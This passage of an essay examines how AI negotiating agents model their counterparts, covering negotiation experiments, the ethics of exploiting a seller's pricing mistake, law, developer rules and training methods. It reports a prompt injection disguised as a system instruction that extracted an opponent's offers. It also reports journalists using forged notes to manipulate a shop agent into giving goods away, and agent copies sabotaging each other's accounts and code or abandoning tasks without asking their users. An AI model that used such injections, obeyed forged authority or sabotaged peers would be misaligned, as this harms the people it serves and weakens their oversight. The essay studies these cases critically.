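Agents that know this little about their users are also hard for their counterparts to interpret. If an agent turns down a detective novel and asks for a history of Rome, its counterpart can infer that the agent ranks the history higher, but for a typical pair of books there is a 39% chance that the user would have preferred the novel. The agent may be reasoning well from a false belief about its user. Its choice looks the same whether or not it matches the user's preference, so the counterpart would do better to ask whether the user has read anything by either author than to study the agent's next three offers.

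According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their users. The researchers re-ran each office's market dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in the earlier experiment, the model affected the outcome of negotiations more than the instructions did.

Instructions had some effect, though. 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report based on one in the *Financial Times*, says that agents told to bargain hard and without mercy did slightly better for their users. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books that ranked lower on their lists so that every agent could bring a book home.

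A counterpart could easily misread such a concession. If it assumes that every agent wants only the best book for its own user, it will take the concession as a sign of weak bargaining and demand more. The cooperative agent was pursuing a different goal, and might have stopped conceding once everyone had a book. It's unclear whether its user would have approved. The organisers wanted everyone to get a book, but someone selling a car would probably not want their agent to accept a lower price for the good of the market.

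### Warm and ruthless negotiators

The largest set of negotiations between AI agents comes from a competition in which people wrote the agents' instructions. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) recruited 253 participants and had every agent negotiate with every other. The agents bargained over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job contract. The first analysis covered about 120,000 negotiations, and the version published in 2026 covers more than 180,000.

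The researchers scored the instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests). Warm agents reached agreement more often. They also earned more points overall in the lease and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading one issue against another. In completed deals, warm agents earned less than others and dominant agents earned more.

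A warm agent can average less per deal even if warmth doesn't lower the price it gets from any given counterpart. Suppose a warm agent closes 80 of 100 deals and gains $50 on average, while a cold one closes 50 and gains $60 on average. The warm agent may have gained the same $60 on the 50 deals that both could close, and about $33 on each of the 30 that only it could close. In that case, its average is lower because it also reached agreement with difficult counterparts, and it still earned more in total, $4,000 to the cold agent's $3,000.

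MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes a participant who instructed an agent to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents often walked away from it, and it struggled to earn much. Its instructions suited a counterpart that will accept any treatment if the price is acceptable, but these agents often refused such treatment, as people often do. However, the organisers' standard instructions reminded every agent that it could walk away, which may have made walking away more common than it would be elsewhere.

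A second agent avoided having to model its counterpart by getting it to reveal its position. It sent what looked like a system instruction, asking the other agent to list three offers, from its opening offer to its final one, and promising that the answers would stay hidden. This is a prompt injection, a message containing disguised commands for the model that reads it. The agent then asked, "How am I supposed to do that?" whenever its counterpart proposed worse terms than the list had revealed. It earned more for itself than any other agent in the first analysis, but ranked in the bottom 4% on its counterparts' ratings of the experience.

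The overall winner's instructions made it prepare at length before each negotiation by working out its own goals and limits, the value of each item, an acceptable price range and a strategy. It also had to consider the other side's likely priorities and what each side knew that the other did not. This is the closest any of these agents came to an explicit model of a counterpart. In the first analysis, the winner reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the top 7% for the value it secured. But considering the counterpart was only one part of its preparation, and Vaccaro and colleagues did not test the agent without that part.

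Instructions mattered in this competition but hardly mattered in Anthropic's markets. One reason is that every agent in the competition ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so only the instructions could make a difference. The participants also had days to test and rewrite them, while an Anthropic employee might have said only "negotiate hard and lowball at first". The conclusions are limited because the competition tested hundreds of negotiating styles on a single small model from 2024, and another model might be less sensitive to kindness or harder to trick.

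People also negotiated with the competition's agents, in 1,550 sessions at the time of the first analysis. Their ratings of the experience correlated at 0.54 with those from AI counterparts. So people will often give high ratings to an agent that other AIs rate highly, but there are many exceptions. The trick with the hidden offers would probably work on very few people.

*LLM Rationalis?* looks more directly at how negotiators read each other, comparing people with four language models in ordinary conversation and in bare exchanges of numbers. People inferred their opponents' positions and adapted to them. The models opened near one extreme of the range in which a deal was possible and aimed for fixed targets, whichever side had the stronger position. Better models did not negotiate better, which seems to contradict Project Deal. Both results could be right if Opus's advantage came mostly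 from a better opening price, which an agent can choose without adapting to anyone.

### A shop that believed its customers

Since 2025, Anthropic has also had a Claude agent called Claudius run a small shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the first months, employees goaded it into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Anthropic later set up a shop in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, and PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) summarises the newspaper's account.

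Nearly 70 journalists chatted with Claudius, and they twice talked it into cutting all its prices to zero. The first time, they persuaded it to embrace its "communist roots". The second time, they used forged notes of a board meeting that suspended the authority of its supervisor, another AI. Claudius also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. It ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

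Reasoning more steps ahead would not have helped much if Claudius believed the notes were genuine. It needed to ask who would gain if they were false. Everyone in the conversation stood to get free goods, and the journalists would also get a good story, so Claudius should have given the notes very little weight until somebody outside the conversation confirmed them. In the earlier examples, a seller who suspected a bluff only had to decide how long to wait, whereas Claudius faced counterparts who could change what it believed about its own instructions.

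The number of customers made the problem much worse. If each of 70 customers independently has a 3% chance of finding an argument that works, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%, and if that customer gets a price cut to zero, everybody benefits. An agent that sells to the public should therefore plan its defences for the most inventive customer rather than the average one, at least for decisions that affect all its stock.

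The newsroom shop is a single case with no comparison, and its customers were trying to break it. Ordinary shoppers would probably try less hard. It is also unclear from the published account whether Claudius believed the forged notes or doubted them and complied anyway. A better model of customers would help with the first fault, but the second calls for a rule that no customer can change the prices.

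### Agents that take each other for enemies

Claudius was too trusting, but Claude models can also be too suspicious. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports that agents work well with other agents they can use like tools, by sending a request and receiving a result, but have more trouble with peers that have their own goals and don't take orders from them.

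In the clearest test, the researchers gave three copies of one model access to the same server and told each to rewrite the same program in a different language. The copies didn't know about each other at first. The copies of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down each other's programs, and disguised their own code as a rival's.

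One copy of Opus 4.6 realised that a rival's watchdog program would shut down anything it didn't recognise, and planned to make its own program identify itself as the rival's. It had worked out exactly how the rival's software would respond, but had misjudged why the rival was there. The other agents were copies of the same model with the same kind of assignment, so if it had asked what could make an agent like itself behave this way, conflicting instructions would have been an obvious answer.

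The models differed greatly in how the conflict ended. Mythos 5, one of the newest, reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, though in some of them one copy first locked the others out and later restored their access. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not end within the four hours allowed. In many of the successful runs, the agents recognised that they had conflicting instructions, apologised, removed their hostile code and asked for a person to decide. Some copies of Mythos 5 instead settled the dispute with a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers gave up their assignments without anyone asking their users.

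The agents' written reasoning gives some idea of what they believed. One copy of Mythos Preview considered cutting off the others' access and noted that this might harm "real colleagues", so it had at least thought of an innocent explanation. Such notes are better evidence of beliefs than prices or outcomes alone, although an agent may not write down everything that influences it.

Two further tests measured how much agents trust what others tell them. In the first, an agent chose between options such as two routes, using reports from four scouts. One scout sometimes lied, and the agent could identify it by noticing that its reports contradicted the others. Nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. As the scout lied more often, the share of good choices fell to 62% for the Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for Mythos 5.

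In the second test, four agents had to choose between two candidates or investments. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had private facts that together favoured the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

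An agent does badly on the first test if it believes an unreliable source, and on the second if it ignores a lone source that happens to be right. Anthropic points out that making a model more suspicious in general would help on the first test and hurt on the second. An agent needs to estimate each source's reliability separately. It can do this when the same scouts report ten or fifteen times, but it has only one message from the stranger who wants the bicycle.

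## What an assistant owes its user and the other side

An agent that has correctly predicted a counterpart's mistake still has to decide whether to profit from it. Poker researchers treat an opponent's mistake as an opportunity, which is fair because poker players have all agreed to try to take each other's money, but people who list their belongings for sale haven't agreed to that.

Suppose a user asks her agent to find a camera, and the agent finds one listed at $40. Similar cameras sell for about $400, and the seller's description rules out offers below $350, so the price is almost certainly missing a zero. The agent can buy the camera at once or write to the seller first.

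### Three views of the mispriced camera

Some would say the agent owes its user full loyalty within the law, and should buy the camera without saying anything to the seller. A user can't watch everything her agent does, so she needs to know that it works only for her. An agent that weighed strangers' interests against hers might give her money away whenever it judged that someone else needed it more. The seller can use an agent too, and checking the listing is that agent's job.

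This argument treats a sale like a trial, where each side has an advocate and a judge watches both. A market usually has no judge, and one side's advocate may be much weaker. In Anthropic's Project Deal, the average price was $24.18 when a seller with the stronger model met a buyer with the weaker one, and $18.63 when both had the stronger model. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) reports a similar concern from Michelle Vaccaro, who led the large negotiation competition. She thinks capable models could give bargaining skill to people who could never afford a representative, but that the gap will widen if the strongest agents go mainly to people with the most resources.

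Full loyalty can also produce sales that should never happen. If the camera is worth $200 to the user and $350 to the seller, a sale at $40 leaves the user $160 better off and the seller $310 worse off, a combined loss of $150.

A more moderate view is that honesty and fair dealing limit an agent's loyalty to its user. The agent may keep its user's top price secret and bargain hard, but it may not lie, mislead or exploit confusion. This also benefits the user, because a buyer who is told of another bid has reason to believe it only if such agents rarely lie. Consideration for the other side may also do little harm to the user's results. Colliander reports that in Anthropic's book-trading experiment, agents with ruthless instructions scored only 0.02 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than agents that also looked after others. But the participants were colleagues swapping books, and none of them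 had made a $360 mistake.

This view doesn't settle the camera case. An agent that clicks "buy" and writes nothing has told no lie, so honesty alone permits the purchase, but people disagree about whether fair dealing does. The answer may depend on what the seller asks. If she writes "Are you happy with the price?", a cheerful yes would deceive her, because it would help keep her from noticing the error.

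The most demanding view is that the agent must point out an obvious mistake. Sending one message takes almost no effort and saves the seller more than $300. The user would want the same courtesy when she sells something herself. If she buys about as often as she sells, the rule saves her about as much on her own mistakes as it loses her on other people's. She also spends less time checking her listings.

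But an agent that doesn't take advantage of the other side's mistake gives up money that its user could have had, and she may not have agreed to that. It is also hard to tell a mistake from a bad bargain. If a collector's agent spots a rare first edition in a box of $40 books, few collectors would want it to tell the seller. The legal scholar Anthony Kronman argued in 1978 that people should be free to keep quiet about knowledge they worked to acquire, because otherwise they would have little reason to acquire it. He thought this argument was much weaker for knowledge gained by chance.

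Kronman's distinction separates these two cases fairly well. The bookseller meant to ask $40 and misjudged what the book was worth, whereas the camera's seller never meant to ask $40, and anyone can see that without expertise. The assistant seems to have a duty to point out slips like this, but not errors of judgment. The user also loses less than it appears, because the law may not let her keep the camera.

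### What the law requires

Courts in several countries refuse to enforce a contract against someone who made a serious mistake about its terms if the other side knew about the mistake. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields*, an English case from 1939, a seller offered hare skins at a price per pound after discussing prices per piece. Because a pound contained about three skins, the price was roughly a third of what the seller intended. The court held that the buyer must have realised the seller had made a mistake and could not enforce the deal. In the United States, the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of the law that many judges follow, lets a party escape some contracts if the other side "had reason to know of the mistake".

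A Singapore case is even closer to the camera listing. An online shop listed printers worth S$3,854 each at S$66, and six buyers ordered 1,606 of them. The courts found, partly from the buyers' online chats with each other, that they knew about the error, and ruled that the shop did not have to honour the orders. An AI agent that writes "this must be a typo" in its working notes may create the same kind of evidence against its user.

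The outcome is less clear when software notices the mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), also from Singapore, trading programs exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on the platform. The Court of Appeal examined what the programmer knew when he wrote the program, found that he had not meant to exploit a mistake, and let the trades stand. Those programs always gave the same output for the same input. A language model can recognise an error that its developers never thought of, so a court might well treat it differently.

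Article 5 of the EU AI Act, whose prohibitions have applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small firms.

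The ban probably doesn't cover buying the camera without mentioning the seller's typing error. An ordinary typing error doesn't come from any of the listed vulnerabilities, and the agent did nothing to change the seller's behaviour, since she had already set the price. The answer could change if she had dementia and the agent pressed her to confirm the sale before a relative could look at it. Lesser pressure could still be unlawful, because Article 5 separately bans certain manipulative and deceptive techniques, and consumer law still applies.

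Lawyers have dealt with these tensions for much longer. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1, which US states have adopted in various forms, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to the other side. The rule's commentary adds that a lawyer generally has "no affirmative duty to inform an opposing party of relevant facts". It also treats a claim about the lowest settlement a client would accept as ordinary bargaining talk, which the rule generally doesn't cover.

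The association is stricter about clerical errors. In a 1986 opinion, its ethics committee considered a lawyer who notices that the other side's lawyer has accidentally left an agreed provision out of the final contract. The committee concluded that the lawyer should point out the omission and needn't ask the client first. The parties in that example had already agreed on the provision, whereas the camera's buyer and seller have agreed on nothing. But the reasoning supports treating a clerical error differently from a poor bargain, even for someone whose job is to represent one side.

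These rules bind lawyers and don't apply directly to software. A developer may borrow them for an AI agent, but the agent won't face professional discipline for breaking them.

### What developers ask of their models

AI companies also write their own rules for how their models should behave. A company can change these rules at any time, and a seller who loses money usually can't sue on the grounds that a model didn't follow them.

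Anthropic published its rules for its Claude models in January 2026, in a document called Claude's constitution. Claude acts on instructions from its "principals", who are Anthropic, the businesses that deploy Claude, and users. A seller on the other side of a deal is not a principal, so Claude should treat her instructions as information rather than orders. But Claude should basically never lie to anyone, and its professional standards include "not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf". Claude should also extend decency and cooperation to other AI agents where appropriate, along with some caution.

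An earlier version, which a user extracted from Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, said that in negotiations Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party but not represent their interests. This rules out reassuring the seller about her price. It may also rule out buying the camera without comment, depending on whether a considerate buyer would speak up and whether taking the camera for a tenth of its value counts as harm. Most people would probably answer yes to both, but users could reasonably expect different behaviour from the same text.

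OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's rules come first, followed by developers' instructions and then users'. Text from tools and quoted documents has no authority unless someone higher up grants it, so an agent that reads a seller's message on a website shouldn't treat it as an order. OpenAI also committed to not letting its models be used for targeted manipulation or "undermining human autonomy".

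The October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec accounts for the other side more clearly. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company reorganised its guidance around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Another is care, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms.

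The agent must still decide which norms are relevant, because a lawyer, an antiques dealer and a neighbour would each handle the camera differently. Worked examples could settle this, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples give little guidance in difficult cases because their answers are obvious for several reasons. Rules also don't guarantee behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models did not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

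### A confused person, a shop or another AI

The agent's duty to speak up is strongest when the seller is confused. Suppose she can't remember which camera she is selling and gives a different price in every message. She may agree to whatever the agent suggests, so telling her about the missing zero isn't enough. The agent should suggest that she ask someone she trusts to check the sale, and it should not buy anything until that person has done so. But it needs good evidence before it treats her as confused, because clumsy sentences may only mean she is writing in her third language.

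A camera shop has a weaker moral claim. It can check its prices, spread the loss over many sales and insure against some errors. But the law of mistake also protects professional sellers, such as the hare-skin dealer and the company that sold printers. A shop is also more likely than a private seller to have meant the price, because shops sometimes sell a few items at a loss to attract customers. Here, the line about offers below $350 makes that unlikely. Without that line, the agent should be less sure that the price is a mistake.

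If another company's AI wrote the listing, the loss still falls on the person that AI represents, who may never have seen the price. It is fair to expect the AI's developer to pay for such errors, but a buyer who keeps the camera doesn't make the developer pay. The agent should therefore speak up here too.

The buyer's agent should point to the two conflicting numbers in the listing so that the other AI can check them. A well-designed seller's agent would then confirm the price with its own user. If it changed its price just because a stranger told it to, the next stranger could talk it down from $400 to $40. The buyer's agent also has to be careful, since a listing at a tenth of the usual price may be part of a fraud.

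### When to ask the user

In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers pursue a client's interests while respecting a fair outcome. Colliander reports that the company was weighing how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation, and how suspicious it could be of other AI agents without becoming "paranoid". 凤凰网 adds that it was working on "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other on behalf of people with conflicting goals. The newspaper relied on unnamed people, Anthropic declined to comment, and the account does not include what the company decided.

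Anthropic's own trials show why an agent might ask its user before closing a deal. The agents in Project Deal closed every sale without consulting anyone, which Anthropic says is not how people should deploy them in the real world. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had judged his taste correctly, but asking him one question would have prevented the purchase.

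Questions also take up the user's attention. Suppose an interruption takes about $2 worth of her attention, and the agent guesses her wishes correctly nine times out of ten. The agent should guess if a wrong guess would cost her $10, because the average loss is $1, but ask if a wrong guess would cost her $360, because the average loss is $36. OpenAI's 2025 rules take a similar approach without the arithmetic. Under them, models should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, ask when appropriate, and take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse.

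In a negotiation, the timing of an agent's questions to its user can also reveal information to the counterpart. If the agent answers most offers within seconds but takes ten minutes to answer one of $240, the counterpart may infer that $240 is close to the user's limit. The agent can avoid this by consulting the user at fixed points, or by settling the likely questions before the negotiation starts.

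According to the newspaper's sources, Anthropic explored having the user sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Colliander compares it to a power of attorney. The document could record what the user wants done about obvious mistakes. She may answer more fairly before she knows whether she will be the one who gains. The document could also show a counterpart what the agent has authority to agree to, as long as the user's price limits stay private and the counterpart can check the signature. The journalists' forged board notes fooled Claudius, or at least led it to comply, because nobody outside the conversation had to confirm them.

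A signed task is of little use if the agent has misunderstood it. Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers compared AI agents with US stockbrokers, who must pass licensing exams and seek the best available price for their clients. The researchers suggested that agents may need similar certification, plus a test of whether the agent has understood the person it represents.

The user's permission also has limits. She can tell her agent to bargain hard or to give the seller a generous price, but she can't authorise fraud. If pointing out a clerical error is part of honest dealing, as the bar association's committee thought it was for lawyers, the agent can do it without asking her. Before users hire the agent, a developer that takes this view should tell them it will point out such errors, even if that means losing a bargain like the $40 camera.

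### The risk of patronising people

An agent can also see mistakes where there are none. In the experiments with gambles, models predicted that people would choose more rationally than they did. A developer might try to correct this by telling its model that people are irrational, and end up with an agent that second-guesses every customer.

Many odd requests make sense to the person behind them. In Project Deal, an agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, which a seller's agent could easily have taken for a malfunction. But the buying agent's user had told it to buy something for itself for under $5, and it had chosen the balls. The man who bought a second copy of his own snowboard had made a mistake, though his purchase looked much more ordinary. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that nobody could have told from the choices alone which purchase was the mistake.

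Refusals are especially easy to dismiss. Suppose a buyer turns down the bicycle at $250, although most people would pay $300. An agent that has read about loss aversion, people's tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, may treat his refusal as a bias and send three more messages to change his mind. Persistence can work, as it does with some simulated counterparts in *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*, but a real buyer doesn't need a good reason to keep his money. The agent may correct a factual error or offer different terms, but it should stop if he still refuses.

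The agent owes the user the same respect. She may want to pay the full $400 for the camera because the seller is a friend, or turn down a profitable sale because she dislikes haggling. The agent can tell her what the choice costs, but it shouldn't quietly replace her goal with a more profitable one. OpenAI's 2025 rules let users easily override many defaults, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". In the 2026 revision, as Newsroom America describes it, OpenAI asks models to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

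The stronger the evidence of a mistake, the more readily an agent should ask a seller about a price. A message is justified if the price seems to be missing a zero and contradicts the seller's own description. A price 20% below the market is usually not enough reason to ask, because many sellers want the money quickly or need the space. If one such listing in 50 contains a mistake, an agent that asked about them all would bother 49 sellers for every one it helped.

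When the agent does ask, it should leave the decision with the seller. It could write, "Your listing gives the price as $40, but the description rules out offers below $350. Which is right?" If she replies that the description is left over from an old listing and that she wants to sell the camera cheaply to somebody who will use it, the agent should buy it for $40.

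## Training an agent's assumptions about its counterparts

An agent may treat a $40 camera as a pricing mistake or a bargain, depending on what it expects of sellers. Training gives it such expectations even if its developer never wrote them down, because it learns whatever works with its training partners.

### What self-play teaches

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself. It has produced superhuman players of zero-sum games such as chess, Go and poker, where an opponent's mistakes can only help. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small games to show why self-play can fail when players share a goal. In the competitive game, the agent expects its move to earn 3, but it earns 7 because its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it chooses a move that would earn 8 if its partner continued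 correctly, but the partner makes a mistake and the agent earns 1.

One experiment used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and carry it to a counter. Both earn 20 points for each soup. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with a program that imitated human players. They had learned rigid habits, such as expecting everybody in a ring-shaped kitchen to walk round in the same direction, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, an agent would wait beside one pot while its partner filled the other.

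Carroll and colleagues then trained an agent to play with a program that imitated people. They built this program from some of the games they had recorded between people, about 16 per kitchen, and used the rest to build a second program for testing the agents in simulation. In a study with 60 people, the new agent outscored the self-play agents in three of five kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits. When users adapt in this way, a developer who looks only at scores can miss an agent's faults.

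An agent can also do badly by relying too heavily on an imitation program. One planning agent that treated such a program as an exact model of its partner got stuck in loops when paired with another program trained on different games played by similar people.

### Practising with varied partners

An agent can learn to adapt to people without any human data. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 Overcooked agents by self-play, each from a different random starting point. They saved three versions of each agent: untrained, half as good as the final version, and final. A new agent then practised with all 96 versions and had to adapt to them because they no longer changed.

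In a study with 114 people, teams of a person and this agent delivered more soups than teams with a self-play agent or an agent trained on human data. People also preferred this agent as a partner. Training with the less skilled versions mattered most, because an agent that practises only with experts doesn't learn how to help a beginner. When the researchers left those versions out, deliveries per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a human-imitation program and from 8.6 to 1.0 with a random partner.

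This result also makes it somewhat less clear why Carroll's agent did well. Its imitation partner behaved more randomly than a self-play partner, and that variety may have helped as much as the resemblance to people. But Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games between people for each kitchen and trained the rival agent on half of that data. Their study shows that training with varied partners can work better than training with a small amount of human data, but it doesn't test how the two would compare if there were much more human data.

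The 96 partners differed in habits and skill, but all had trained for the same reward, so training with them prepares an agent for counterparts who make mistakes but not for those who want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where players can make onion soup or tomato soup, which takes more steps. Skilled self-play partners all make onion soup. If a person dislikes onions and starts on tomato soup, an agent trained with those partners disrupts the person's plan.

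*PopGen* (2026) found a similar lack of variety in groups of self-play partners, most of which concentrated on fetching onions. Agents trained with larger and more varied groups had better worst-case results with new partners.

Training can vary the setting as well as the partners. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with many partners in many kitchens and had it predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later. To predict this well, the agent has to anticipate its partner's move. When trained without the prediction task, it coordinated less well with agents from other training runs. The researchers could also estimate a partner's skill from the agent's internal state. In games with 73 people, the agent scored higher than five rival agents, although four of them had trained in the two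 test kitchens and it had not.

### Building up from a random player

Cooperative agents can also develop private codes. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints about colour or number. Carroll and colleagues mention agents trained by self-play that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was safe to play, a convention no person would immediately understand.

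Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, tried to prevent such codes with level-k training. The level-0 player makes random legal moves, which can't carry a code, so a level-1 agent trained with it has to rely on the hints' literal meaning. A level-2 agent trains with the level-1 agent, and so on up to level 5.

When the researchers trained the levels one after another, the agents learned codes again. A level-5 agent scored 22.8 out of 25 with the level-4 agent it had trained with, but 17.0 with level-4 agents from other runs of the same procedure. It also lost all its points through repeated mistakes in about 20% of games with unfamiliar partners, compared with 0.4% with its training partner. When all levels trained at the same time, it scored 23.5 with its training partner and 23.2 with unfamiliar ones. Each agent's partner was still changing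 and partly random during this training, so the agent had less chance to learn a code that only one partner used.

The final agent learned to respond to all the levels, with most weight on the highest two. It scored 16.6 with a program that had learned to imitate people by training on about 209,000 online games. With the same program, the level-5 agent scored 15.9 when the levels had trained together and 13.0 when they had trained in sequence. The best of these scores is well below what the agents achieved with each other. Cui and colleagues didn't test the agents with people.

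Cui and colleagues also trained agents on a cognitive hierarchy, in which each level practises with a mixture of all lower levels. The level-5 agent scored only 14.6 when paired with the imitation program. They suggest that low-level partners made hints less reliable, so the agent had less reason to give them. A model that describes a group of strangers well may therefore be a poor source of training partners.

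### Keeping an agent close to human play

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. A player rarely gets far without help from others, even in the version where players can't talk. A self-play agent called DORA played a two-player version at a superhuman level but did badly in the full game with agents unlike itself. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept their agents closer to human play by penalising departures from a model of human moves. Each player in training maximises

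u(π) − c × D(π, τ)

where π is the player's probability of choosing each action, u(π) is its expected payoff, and τ is the probability that the human model gives each action. D, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π departs from τ:

D(π, τ) = sum over all actions a of π(a) × ln[π(a) / τ(a)]

D is zero when the player chooses exactly as the human model predicts, and it grows as the player favours moves that people seldom make. The weight c sets how much D matters. If the expected payoffs of the actions are fixed, the optimal π(a) is proportional to τ(a) × exp(u(a)/c). This is the logit formula with a lambda of 1/c, except that it weights each action by its probability under the human model instead of treating all actions alike.

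Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, although A is worth 4 and B is worth 5.

| Weight on the penalty (c) | How often the player chooses B |
|---|---|
| No limit | 10% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.1 | More than 99.9% |
| 0 | 100% |

A player that puts a very large weight on human habits copies people, including their blunders, while one with a weight of zero ignores those habits and may settle on conventions that people don't share. A player with a moderate weight keeps most human habits but avoids serious mistakes. For example, if B were worth 5 less than A, a player with a weight of 1 would choose B less than 0.1% of the time.

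Bakhtin and colleagues treated different weights as different types of player. Their agent, Diplodocus, assumes that the other players could have any of several weights, but chooses its own moves with a low weight. It therefore expects fairly human play from them without having to play that way itself.

The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus and two older kinds of agent in 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who didn't know which player was the agent.

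| Agent | Average share of the points | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| Best response to imitated human play | 23% | 6 |
| DORA (self-play) | 13% | 32 |

Seven equally strong players would each average 14%. Each agent played 50 games, with standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so Diplodocus clearly beat DORA. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Diplodocus's lead over the best-response agent could be chance, though in games among AI agents the lead was about 10 points.

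In another of their comparisons, an agent that began by imitating people and continued with unrestricted self-play became steadily worse at predicting human moves. Initial training on human behaviour is therefore not enough if later training doesn't preserve what the agent learned.

### Prompting a language model to think about others

A language model starts with assumptions learned from human writing, and later training can shift them, as when instruction tuning seems to make models more cooperative. The easiest way to change these assumptions is to describe the counterpart in the prompt, but this often fails. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told models whether they would keep the same partner or change partners between rounds. Three models cooperated heavily either way, while two others cooperated more when partners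 changed, the opposite of what people did.

A prompt can also prescribe a procedure. In *K-Level Reasoning*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 predict each opponent's move from that opponent's past moves, in a separate step, before choosing its own move. For deeper reasoning, the model repeats the procedure, first predicting what each opponent will predict. With four opponents, following this procedure literally takes 5 model calls for two levels of reasoning, 21 for three and 85 for four.

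In a game where players try to guess 0.8 times the average guess, GPT-4 with two-level prompts won 65% of rounds on average against copies of itself prompted in several other ways. It won 40% when asked to predict its opponents and choose its own number in a single answer. The gap was smaller in a bargaining game, at 59% to 54%. Three-level prompts raised GPT-4's average depth of reasoning in the guessing game from 0.25 to 1.89, close to the 1.91 of financial newspaper readers.

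Recent reasoning models already follow long chains of best responses when they know how an opponent reasons, so they may gain less from these prompts. Zhang and colleagues also argue that a model's predictions become more accurate as it sees more of an opponent's moves. They assume the opponent follows one fixed strategy, so their argument doesn't cover an opponent that changes its play to mislead the model.

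Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Thoughts*, combined a language model with simulations. They asked Llama 2, a model from 2023, for a first strategy, then repeatedly asked it for replies to earlier strategies. They compared three ways of choosing which earlier strategies to reply to:

- Iterated best response uses only the latest strategy, as in level-k.
- Fictitious play uses an equal mixture of all earlier rounds, much as in a cognitive hierarchy.
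- Policy-space response uses a Nash equilibrium among the strategies collected so far.

The first two methods tested the replies in simulated games and kept the ones that earned the most, while the third added the most common reply to its collection.

In a game where two players divide troops among battlefields, iterated best response cycled every three rounds. Each strategy beat the one before it but could lose to an older one, and an opponent who knew the current strategy could always beat it. Fictitious play and policy-space response were much harder to exploit. All three methods usually did at least as well as asking the model directly, but none worked best in every game.

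These methods work only in games whose payoffs a computer can calculate, which rules out a bicycle sale. Like self-play, they are also limited because every simulated opponent comes from the same model. They may make an agent harder to beat without making it better at predicting people.

### Training language models on human choices and on other agents

Fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's parameters with further examples, can teach a model what people actually do. To build Centaur, described in *Nature* in 2025, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to predict more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of the training data better than the original Llama model did, and better than specialised psychological models in almost every experiment. But most of these experiments had no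 second player. People chose between gambles, for example, or learned which of several slot machines paid best. The results therefore support fine-tuning on human data more strongly for predicting individual choices than for predicting bargaining.

An agent that can predict people must still choose a good response. *CollabBench* (June 2026) called language models' collaboration with varied partners in settings such as games "largely unexplored", but some recent work trains models against other agents.

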